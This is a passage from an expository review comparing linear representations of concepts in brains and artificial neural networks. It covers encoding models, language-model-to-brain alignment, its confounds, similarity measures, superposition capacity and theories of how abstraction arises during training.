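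Modeling brain responses to films and stories requires an extra step because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by several seconds. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, recommend copying each feature at several delays and giving each copy its own regression weight. From a good prediction, they conclude only that the brain area represents some of the information in the features.

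### Maps of word meaning

The features in an encoding model don't have to come from a neural network. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, described each noun with 25 numbers, which measured how often it appeared with verbs such as "eat", "push" and "ride" in a trillion words of text. They scanned nine people looking at 60 labelled pictures, six times each. Their model predicts the activity at voxel v as

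c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₂₅f₂₅,

where each f is the noun's score for one verb and each c is a weight fitted to that voxel. The predicted brain image for "celery" is therefore a weighted sum of 25 images, one for each verb.

To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues fitted it to 58 of the 60 nouns, predicted brain images for the other two, and matched the predictions to the real images. The model was right 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 70% when they removed all nouns in the test nouns' categories from the training data, and 62% when both test nouns came from one category, such as celery and corn. The features therefore captured broad differences in meaning better than fine ones.

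This model has the same form as Elhage and colleagues' definition of linear representation. Mitchell and colleagues call the assumption that features add up "debatable" and defend it partly by noting that linear models are common in fMRI research. Their results show that adding features works moderately well for new nouns, but multiplying them might work as well or better.

Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) applied the approach on a larger scale in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. Seven people listened to more than two hours of radio stories. The researchers described each word by how often it occurred near each of 985 common words, fitted models to predict brain activity from these descriptions, and tested the models on a new ten-minute story. The models predicted activity in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex.

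Huth and colleagues then used the weights to map which topics raised each voxel's response. They found about four dimensions of meaning that people shared. The strongest ran from words about people and social life to words about places, numbers and physical sensations. Their atlas divides the cortex into areas that respond most to particular topics, 77 in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right. The brain may well use many more than four dimensions, because the number found depends on how much data they had and how noisy it was, and because neighbouring neurons with opposite preferences can cancel out within a voxel.

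A linear encoding model can also make the brain look as though it has consistent directions. In *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, researchers used recordings from 19 people listening to stories to fit a matrix B that turns a word's 300-number vector into predicted responses at 59,421 voxels. Because B is linear,

B·king − B·queen = B·(king − queen).

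If "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors, the predicted changes in brain activity must be parallel too, unless the linear map B sends these differences to zero. This would be true even if the brain had no consistent direction for gender. Researchers would have to compare the measured responses to find out whether it does.

### From image networks to visual cortex

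Yamins and colleagues used networks to predict the same IT recordings that Majaj and colleagues had decoded. For each of the 168 sites, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's output units to the site's responses to some of the images and tested it on the rest. They did this for thousands of small image networks.

Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.78 among 2,043 networks from an automated search for good categorisation. The search used no neural data, yet its best networks predicted IT as well as networks chosen to predict IT.

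The researchers then built a larger network with four layers, using objects and categories that did not appear in the test images. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Each layer predicted IT better than the one before, and the middle layers predicted V4 well.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether object categories alone could explain how well the network predicted IT. They used a hypothetical observer that had every correct category label. It predicted IT better than chance but much less well than the network did, so the network and IT share more than the categories. However, the network left about half of the explainable variance unexplained. The regression also fitted a separate weighted sum of network units to each site, so no single unit had to respond like an IT neuron.

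### Language models and the brain

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The best models explained nearly all the explainable variance in some datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which suggested that the brain might also process language by predicting upcoming words.

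This explanation has a problem. A language model's last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* notes that layers nearer the middle usually predict brain activity best. Learning to predict words may instead give a model generally useful features, some of which the brain also represents.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models predicted activity in a wide network of brain areas in all three languages. But differences in how well each layer predicted this activity did not follow surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. Nor did they follow the number of dimensions that a layer's activity occupies, as they might if models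 and brains were compressing information in the same way.

Researchers can also predict brain activity from the operations inside a model. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* used the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words into the current one. In BERT, these outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the activation vectors they help to build. In the earlier layers, they explained more unique variance than the vectors did. Researchers can use these outputs to study how the brain combines words, but the results also show that two quite different quantities in one network can produce similar prediction scores.

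*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used LLaMA3-70B to predict human judgements and also compared the model with brain activity. The researchers gave the model examples that paired descriptions with words, followed by a description of another object, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". They recorded the model's activation vector just before it named the object. Similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for a standard set of word vectors. Odd-one-out choices based on the vectors matched a person's choice 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 68%.

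For the brain comparison, the researchers used scans of three people who had viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. They averaged each voxel's responses to all the photographs of an object and tested the regression on objects left out of its training data. The language model's vectors predicted activity across much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

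They then compared these vectors with 66 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. To separate the contributions of two sets of features A and B, they fitted each set alone and both together. The variance that only A explains is

R²(A and B) − R²(B).

If A alone explains 25% of the variance, B alone 22% and both together 30%, then 8% is unique to A, 5% is unique to B, and they share 17%. In higher visual areas, the language model's vectors and the human dimensions explained much of the same variance. The model's vectors explained a modest amount that the human dimensions did not, and the human dimensions explained more unique variance in early areas such as V1. The researchers think the results support the biological plausibility of the model's concepts. The regression shows that those concepts help predict the brain's responses, but not that the model and the brain represent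 them in the same way.

### Splitting brain activity into patterns

Researchers can also look for concepts in brain activity much as they search a language model with a sparse autoencoder. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. For each brain region, they looked for a set of patterns whose weighted sums approximate every response. They compared sparse autoencoders with older methods such as independent component analysis, which looks for patterns that vary independently.

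To interpret a pattern, the researchers took the 0.2% of images that activated it most and had AI models check which of about 1,300 concepts each image contained. A pattern matched a concept if at least half of these images contained the concept, with an allowance for rare concepts. They chose the best matches on one half of the images and scored them on the other half. The table shows how many concepts had a matching pattern, averaged over the eight people.

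| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

The matches included patterns for surfing, open mouths and stone buildings. The last column adds a separate encoding model's predicted responses to about 120,000 images that nobody in the scanner had seen. These predicted responses made a large difference, so the clarity of some of the new patterns may come from that model rather than from the brain. Wasserman and colleagues checked their interpretations against measured responses, and they say targeted experiments are needed to confirm the new patterns.

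As with sparse autoencoders for language models, finding such patterns doesn't test the assumption that activity is a sum of them. We also can't learn much about how a pattern behaves for other images from the ones that activate it most. For instance, a pattern might be strongly active for beach photographs of surfing but change direction for drawings of surfers.

### Confounds in the stimuli

LLaMA3-70B had received only text, but its vectors predicted activity even in V1, which responds mainly to edges and other simple features at particular places in an image. The photographs probably explain this result. Pictures of bananas tend to share certain curves, and pictures of buildings tend to share vertical lines, so any features that identify the object will partly predict V1's average response to it. The model's vectors can therefore predict brain activity even if the two systems process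 information in completely different ways.

Time can be a confound in experiments that use stories. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so a voxel's response at one moment resembles its response a few seconds later. If researchers assign moments to the training and test sets at random, many test moments will have near-duplicates in the training set. A regression can then predict the test responses from any features that identify the part of the story. Researchers can largely prevent this by using "contiguous" splits, which keep whole stretches of a story together in the same set.

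Some researchers had concluded that the architecture of language models must be brain-like, because untrained models predicted brain activity surprisingly well. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* used contiguous splits to study GPT2-XL with random weights. In all three datasets, word position and the rate at which words appeared predicted activity about as well as the untrained model. Together, these simple features accounted for more than 98% of the variance that the model explained. The study also accounts for most of the variance that trained models explain.

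Researchers can include suspected confounds in the regression and check how much the network adds to the prediction. Huth and colleagues did this in 2016 with word rate and speech sounds. The method controls only for confounds that somebody has thought of, and it can remove too much. If the brain represents a word's position in a sentence, for example, controlling for position removes a genuine part of the match.

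### When unlike systems match

A regression can also build a match that is not present in the network's units. In the three-unit code for the four objects, which carries s, c and s·c, suppose a neuron fires only for red squares. Its firing rate is proportional to

1 + s + c + s·c,

which is 4 for the red square and 0 for the other three objects. A regression from the three units therefore predicts this neuron perfectly, although none of them responds only to red squares. The same code could predict any other pattern of responses to these four objects.

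Testing on new stimuli reduces this problem, but a layer with thousands of units still allows a huge number of weighted sums, some of which may predict a neuron's response fairly well. Defenders of encoding models can reply that most sets of features don't allow such a good prediction. Pixels and older models of vision did much worse than Yamins and colleagues' network with the same kind of regression. Predicting network activity from brain activity, as well as the reverse, is a stricter test because a rich code can predict a simple one but not vice versa.

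Different networks often get similar scores. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* concludes that the match between language models and brains depends less on a model's architecture or the choice of layer than researchers had thought, and reveals less about shared computations. It considers the possibility that the scores mostly reflect the meanings of individual words, which very different models can capture. Some models do get different scores, as the Yamins study showed, but similar scores are weak evidence that two networks work in similar ways.

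Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a more direct sign that networks differ from people. They began with a natural image or sound and generated a new one that produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. When they used late layers, people often couldn't recognise the new image or sound at all, although the network responded to it almost as it did to the original. Changes to the networks made the generated stimuli easier to recognise but did not remove the discrepancy.

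If two images produce the same activity in a layer, any encoding model based only on that layer must predict the same brain response to both. But if a person sees a dog in one image and only noise in the other, their brain must respond differently somewhere. The model will be wrong about at least one of the images there, even if it did well on natural photographs. Feather and colleagues also found that a network's score on standard brain comparisons poorly predicted whether people could recognise the stimuli generated from it.

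### Choosing how much to allow

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argued that the choice of map should depend on a study's purpose. They considered three aims (accurate prediction, interpretability and biological plausibility) and found that none always requires a linear map. If researchers want to know what information a downstream neuron could extract in roughly one step, a linear map is a natural choice. If they want to know whether a brain area contains any information about certain features, a nonlinear map may detect more of it. They also recommended reporting a map's complexity, because a linear map with thousands of adjustable weights may be more flexible than a small nonlinear one.

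Researchers can also use comparisons that permit fewer transformations than linear regression. Some allow only a rotation of one system's activity, and others match individual units one to one. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between stimuli in each system without fitting a map. The table compares the two-unit code (s, c) with two alternatives, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

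| Comparison | (s, c) with (s, 10c) | (s, c) with (s + c, s − c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation or reflection, and overall scaling | 0.77 | 1 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation of matched units | 1 | 0.71 |

In the first alternative, colour affects the activity ten times as much as shape does. Linear regression is unaffected by this difference, but the two measures that depend on distances detect it. In the second alternative, each unit mixes shape and colour. Only the unit-by-unit comparison detects this, because the distances between the objects keep the same proportions. A linear readout can recover both shape and colour from all three codes, so researchers who care only about linear readability may have no reason to prefer the strictest measure. That measure matters more to researchers who want to know what single neurons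 do.

In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise pictures while compressing each category into a list of 20 numbers. They compared the distances between 95 objects in these lists with the distances between the same objects in the visual cortex activity of 26 people who named them. After controlling for the visual features that the network received as input, the correlation was 0.04.

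The correlation is tiny, although it was consistent across 30 separately trained copies of the network. Noise in the scans lowers the correlation, so it can't be compared directly with scores that researchers have divided by a noise ceiling. The comparison also used no fitted weights, which could have improved the match. The statistical test treated the networks as the sample, so it shows that new copies of the network would probably give a similar result, but not that new people would.

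### What a linear map preserves

A good linear map from a network to a brain shows that the brain activity it predicts can be computed as weighted sums of network activity, but not that either system represents concepts as directions. Suppose a network and a brain both represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Monday at a different place on each. Rotating one circle gives a perfect match, but neither system has a single direction for "later in the week". The match can even be perfect when a linear readout can't recover a concept from either system, as with the two single units carrying s·c in the first section.

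Encoding models can still help make the case for directions when researchers have other evidence about the network. A linear map keeps parallel lines parallel, unless it shrinks them to a point. If a concept has the same direction in every context in a network, and a linear map perfectly predicts the brain's activity from the network's activity, then the concept must also have the same direction in every context in the brain, or no effect there. Real maps are far from perfect. Yamins and colleagues' best network left about half of the explainable variance in IT unexplained, and that half could include changes in a concept's direction from one context to another.

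## Mathematical explanations of why linear structure appears

A network and a brain might both represent concepts linearly because they work in similar ways, or because the same pressures produced linear codes in two very different systems. Several mathematical arguments describe such pressures. Some apply to any system that computes weighted sums of its own activity, while others depend on how artificial networks learn.

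### The last step is a weighted sum

Most networks compute their output from weighted sums of the activity in the last hidden layer. No weighted sum of two inputs s and c gives their XOR, so training a network to output XOR has to change the earlier layers until the last hidden layer represents something like s·c. Any concept that such a network learns to output accurately must therefore be linearly readable from its last hidden layer.

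This argument applies only to concepts that the network has to report, and it doesn't show that they have a constant direction. For example, a last layer that encodes s, c and s·c is sufficient for reporting shape, even though its abstraction score for shape is 0.

The argument is weaker for brains. Neurons that trigger a response roughly add up their inputs, so learning or evolution may favour activity that conveys information through such sums. But dendrites can also combine inputs nonlinearly, and it is unclear whether the brain adjusts its early stages of processing to reduce errors in its final output, as network training does.

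Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, also tried to explain constant directions. In their simplified model of language, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(f·g), where f is the text's vector and g is the word's, as in the last layer that Park and colleagues studied.

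Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts. Whenever a text leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" over "king" should then equal the odds of "woman" over "man", so

f·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f·(g(woman) − g(man)).

The two differences between word vectors must be the same, except in directions perpendicular to the vectors of all such texts. Gender therefore has a shared direction across the word pairs. This result assumes that concepts are independent, but few concepts in real language are.

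Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need independence. It concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever way reduces its error fastest. Some texts rule out one gender completely, but exp(f·g) never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the vectors further apart. Suppose that a text requiring a female word has the vector (1, 1) and a text requiring a male word has the vector (−1, 1). If Δ is the vector for a female word minus the vector for its male counterpart, training reduces

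exp(−Δ·(1, 1)) + exp(Δ·(−1, 1)).

Suppose the difference Δ starts at (0, 1) for "queen" and "king" and at (0, −1) for "woman" and "man", so the two differences point in opposite directions. For both pairs, gradient descent increases the first coordinate without limit and shrinks the second towards zero. When the first coordinate reaches 3, the second is about 0.06 for one pair and −0.06 for the other, and the cosine similarity of the two differences has risen from −1 to over 0.99.

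The proof covers only a small part of the training problem, in which each text determines the value of a single concept. Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with three to seven concepts and texts that determined every possible combination of them. The differences between word vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. But when the texts always determined two concepts together, the direction for one depended on the value of the other. In LLaMA-2, directions computed from translated passages aligned better with the matching word directions than with others, but less closely than in the simulations.

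The theory applies only to the vectors at a language model's output, but experiments have usually found the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One possible reason is that each layer begins by computing weighted sums, so concepts represented linearly in a middle layer are easier for the next layer to use. The last layers may then lose some of this structure as they become specialized for predicting a single next word. But a middle layer does not have to give each concept a direction, because later layers can decode a nonlinear representation.

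In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument, which they apply to both brains and networks. They assume that underlying variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate each image. Turning the variables into an image is highly nonlinear, and so is turning the image into activity. But they argue that for a network trained to classify, the two steps together are linear if they lose no information about the variables, every variable matters for the task, and training has found the best possible solution. As an illustration, they added an image network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activity for a picture of both. The assumptions are much harder to check for a brain, since nobody has a list of the variables or knows how close the brain is to the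 best solution.

Beren Millidge suggests, in a post he calls "highly speculative", that gradient descent may also produce linear codes simply because nonlinear codes are hard to find this way. But gradient descent can find some nonlinear codes, such as the one in Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks, which uses magnitude to encode order.

### Room for many concepts

Even without training, a system with enough units makes many groupings linearly separable. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many there are. N inputs can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2ᴺ ways. If the inputs are points in d dimensions, with no special alignment such as three on a line, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

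2[1 + C(N − 1, 1) + C(N − 1, 2) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four objects in two dimensions, this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones are XOR and its reverse.

With 100 units, a flat boundary can produce every two-group labelling of up to 101 inputs, exactly half the labellings of 202, and fewer than one in 100 million of the labellings of 300. This count applies equally to brains and networks, and it helps explain why nonlinear mixing, which adds dimensions, makes so many groupings readable. A readout that perfectly separates far more inputs than twice the number of units is unlikely to have done so by chance.

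Superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units, works only when few of those concepts are present at once. For example, two units can store three concepts along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The readout for each concept is the dot product of the activity with that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answers in both cases. But if all three are present, their vectors cancel out and the activity is the same as if none were.

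Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many units this takes. They assume that there are m possible concepts, of which at most k are present at once, and that the activity is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and aᵢ is its direction. A readout with weights bᵢ then gives

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + interference,

where the interference is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other concepts. If no strength exceeds 1, the interference stays below ε as long as each unwanted dot product is smaller than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k²/ε². It also has to grow with the logarithm of m, because with more concepts there are more pairs that might happen to be unusually close.

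For a fixed error, about k²·log m units are therefore enough. Garg and colleagues also proved that any linear readout needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k), so no other arrangement of directions could reduce the number much further. A nonlinear readout needs only about k·log(m/k), for example by finding the combination of concepts with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activity. Ignoring constant factors, a million concepts with 10 present at once would take about 1,400 units with a linear readout and 115 with a nonlinear one. With 100 present at once, the figures are about 138,000 and 920. The number of units needed grows much faster with the number of concepts present at once than with the number of possible concepts.

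A layer can therefore store concepts as directions even when it has too few units for linear readouts to recover them. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear storage and linear readability as occurring together. Garg and colleagues also found that each readout's weights have to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other concepts, but the concept directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to each other. The angles between concept directions are thus a poor guide to whether a layer keeps the concepts distinct.

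These bounds apply to any list of activity levels, including firing rates, though noise would increase the number of neurons needed. They show that linear storage of many concepts is possible, but not that a brain or a trained network uses it.

### Learning a concept from a few examples

People can often recognise a new kind of animal after seeing only a few pictures of it. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, asked what kind of neural activity makes this possible. In their theory, a learner sees m examples of each of two new concepts, averages the neural activity for each concept, and assigns a new picture to the concept with the nearer average. This is a prototype model, so the boundary between the two concepts is flat, but it uses neural activity instead of features chosen by the experimenter.

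Each concept's pictures produce a cloud of points in activation space. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, explain that a few properties of these clouds determine the error. If the two clouds are equally large, vary in different directions and don't vary along the line between their centres, the theory simplifies to

accuracy ≈ Φ(½·S·√(mD)).

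Here S is the squared distance between the centres divided by the squared radius of a cloud, D is the effective number of dimensions in which each cloud varies, and Φ is again the normal probability function. With S = 0.2, five examples and D = 20, accuracy is about 84%. Either doubling S or increasing D to 80 raises it to 98%. Extra dimensions help because the error in an average then rarely points in the same direction as a new picture's deviation from the centre.

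Researchers have tested the theory in both brains and artificial networks. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that learning from a few examples works well with activity from a trained image network and poorly with activity from an untrained network or with pixels. In the visual system, this learning improves from V1 to V4 to IT. The theory explains which geometry makes new concepts easy to learn with a linear readout, but not how a brain or network acquires that geometry.

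### How a direction becomes consistent

Yang and colleagues studied how a concept's abstraction score changes during training. Their model uses the four coloured shapes. Apart from a constant and some noise, each input is

x = s·x_S + c·x_C + s·c·x_SC,

where x_S, x_C and x_SC are vectors at right angles to one another. The last term is the interaction, which makes the direction for shape differ between red and blue objects. The ratio of the interaction's squared length to that of the shape term is

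νx = |x_SC|² / |x_S|².

An input's abstraction score for shape is (1 − νx)/(1 + νx). The same formula gives the score for the three-unit code with a product unit of strength k, with k² in place of νx.

The outputs the network has to learn have their own ratio, νy. It is 0 if these outputs represent shape and colour separately, and larger if they also depend on the combination of the two.

The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It can't compute anything that a single weighted sum couldn't, but its hidden layer can strengthen one part of the input more than another. Let λ be the squared strength of one term, such as shape, in the hidden layer, and let λx and λy be its squared strengths in the inputs and target outputs. Yang and colleagues show that λ changes at the rate

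2γλ·λx·λy / (1 + γλ)²,

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on large output weights.

Late in training, when γλ is large, this rate is close to 2λx·λy/(γλ). The square of λ therefore grows in proportion to λx·λy, and λ itself in proportion to √(λx·λy). The ratio of interaction to shape in the hidden layer approaches √(νx·νy), so the final abstraction score is

(1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

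Suppose that in the inputs the interaction is as strong as shape (νx = 1), but in the outputs it is much weaker (νy = 0.04). The abstraction score is then 0 for the inputs and 0.92 for the outputs. The hidden layer's final score is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 0.67. If either νx or νy were 0, the final score would be 1.

With L hidden layers, the final ratio in the last hidden layer is νx^(1/(L + 1)) × νy^(L/(L + 1)). If νx is 1 and νy is 0.04, four hidden layers give a ratio of 0.076 and an abstraction score of 0.86. The scores in the four layers are 0.31, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86, because each layer reduces the ratio by the same factor. Adding layers raises the final score only if the outputs are more abstract than the inputs. If νx were 0.04 and νy were 1, going from one hidden layer to four would lower the final score from 0.67 to 0.31.

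The score can also rise above its final value during training. Early on, when γλ is small, each term grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λx·λy. If νx·νy is below 1, shape grows faster than the interaction and becomes much larger before the interaction catches up. Smaller starting weights make this stage longer and bring the peak closer to 1. If they are very small, training may well end before the score falls. Networks trained on the same data for the same time can therefore have different abstraction scores only because their starting weights differed in size.

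To solve the equations, Yang and colleagues assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, that the four kinds of object are equally common, and that shape, colour and the interaction stay at right angles to one another. For deeper networks, they also assume that every layer strengthens a given term equally. Real networks break these assumptions, so the researchers trained small nonlinear image classifiers on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Larger starting weights lowered the highest abstraction score reached, and deeper networks ended with higher scores, as the theory predicts.

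The higher scores in IT than in V4 also fit the result for depth. But DiCarlo and Cox's account of gradual untangling would predict something similar, and it doesn't require the brain to learn by gradient descent.

### What nonlinearities do to a direction

A network needs nonlinearities to compute XOR, but they can also make a concept's direction less consistent. Suppose four units receive the totals s + c, s − c, −s + c and −s − c, where s (shape) and c (colour) are each 1 or −1. Turning a circle into a square changes these totals by (2, 2, −2, −2), whatever its colour, so the abstraction score for shape is 1. If each unit then replaces negative totals with zero, each object activates a different unit and no others, and the score falls to 0, as with dedicated concept cells.

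Yang and colleagues proved more generally that, for extremely wide layers in their two-concept model, the nonlinearity multiplies the abstraction score by a number between 0 and 1. They proved this for ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, for a "leaky" ReLU, which only shrinks them, and for an S-shaped curve. This doesn't contradict the result that deeper layers are more abstract, because the weighted sums in the next layer can raise the score again.

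The choice of nonlinearity also affects what the network learns. Networks with S-shaped nonlinearities reach final scores close to those the linear theory predicts. With ReLU, what the network learns depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs. If νy is 0 and shape and colour are equally strong, a linear network always reaches a score of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. The ReLU network's score approaches −1 as νx becomes very large.

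The researchers then tested whether removing a nonlinearity from a trained model makes its concepts more consistent. They used the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, whose blocks of layers contain GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They turned off the nonlinear part of one block at a time, ran the model again and measured that block's output. In DINOv3, the abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same at all 24 blocks.

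In Gemma 4, they changed only the final block and tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. The average abstraction score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every concept. When probes were trained on half the pairs and tested on the other half, their average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell only for French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

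The direction of these changes supports the theory, but the gain for probes is small and comes from one kind of concept in one language model. The proof doesn't cover GELU or layers of ordinary width. Removing the nonlinearity also changes how much the block adds to the activity, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Linear in the weights

Another theory calls networks "linear" in a different sense. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that as layers become extremely wide, training changes the output f(x, θ) in almost the same way as it would change

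f(x, θ₀) + G(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ lists the network's weights, θ₀ lists their starting values, and G(x) measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the output for input x. This expression is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, just as w·x² is linear in w but not in x. The expression doesn't imply that any layer has a direction for "dog".

The theory may help explain some of the evidence on Millidge's list, such as the success of averaging two networks' weights. If both networks stay close to the same starting weights and the approximation holds, the averaged network's output is the average of their outputs. This would be true even if neither network represented any concept linearly.

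However, the theory can't explain how training creates new representations. In extremely wide networks, the weights and the activity of the hidden layers barely change during training. The small weight changes add up to a different output, but the network only learns how to combine the fixed, random features in G(x). A concept would therefore have almost the same representation before and after training. This doesn't fit the image networks in which learning from a few examples worked well only after training. The theory still accurately predicted the outputs of some networks of practical size, so a theory can predict what a network outputs and still miss how its internal activity changes.

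In Yang and colleagues' model, abstraction similarly never rises above its final value when the starting weights are large. When the starting weights are small, the hidden layer changes much more, and the model predicts a temporary peak in abstraction.

### Similar systems or similar readouts

If a brain and a network both have to encode information so that it can be read out with weighted sums, researchers should be able to decode "car" from both, even if the two have little else in common. A match in properties that linear readability does not determine would be better evidence that they are alike.

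One such property is how a system makes its concepts easy to separate, since either a greater distance between the concepts' centres or more dimensions can give the same accuracy. St-Yves and colleagues measured both using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Differences in accuracy between areas of the visual cortex came mainly from the distance between centres. In the early and middle layers of image networks, accuracy improved mainly because the number of dimensions grew. The research institute ELSC also reports "striking differences" as well as similarities in Sorscher and colleagues' comparison of monkey cortex with networks.

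St-Yves and colleagues provide evidence that brains and networks can reach similar results with different geometries. However, they based their main results on brain activity predicted by a network fitted to the scans, because the measured responses were noisy. The fitted network could have altered the geometry, although the theory also predicted errors accurately from the measured responses. In both brains and networks, greater distance between concepts still went with fewer dimensions.

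Researchers could also compare which concepts fail to keep their direction. A network trained on an animal's images and tasks should predict the animal's abstraction score for each pair of concepts, including scores near or below zero. Some of this match could come from the shared images, because νx depends on them. To control for this, researchers could keep the images the same and change the task. One group of animals would report shape and colour separately, and another would also report whether an object was a red square or a blue circle. Yang and colleagues' formula predicts less consistent directions in the second group. The need for a linear readout doesn't predict this difference, because shape can be equally easy to read in both.

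If a brain learns like a network with small starting weights, a concept's direction should become more consistent early in training and then less consistent as training continues, even while the animal's performance stays high. Researchers have recorded neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex as a shared direction for context emerged. Continuing such recordings long after the animals have mastered the task would test whether that direction later becomes less consistent.
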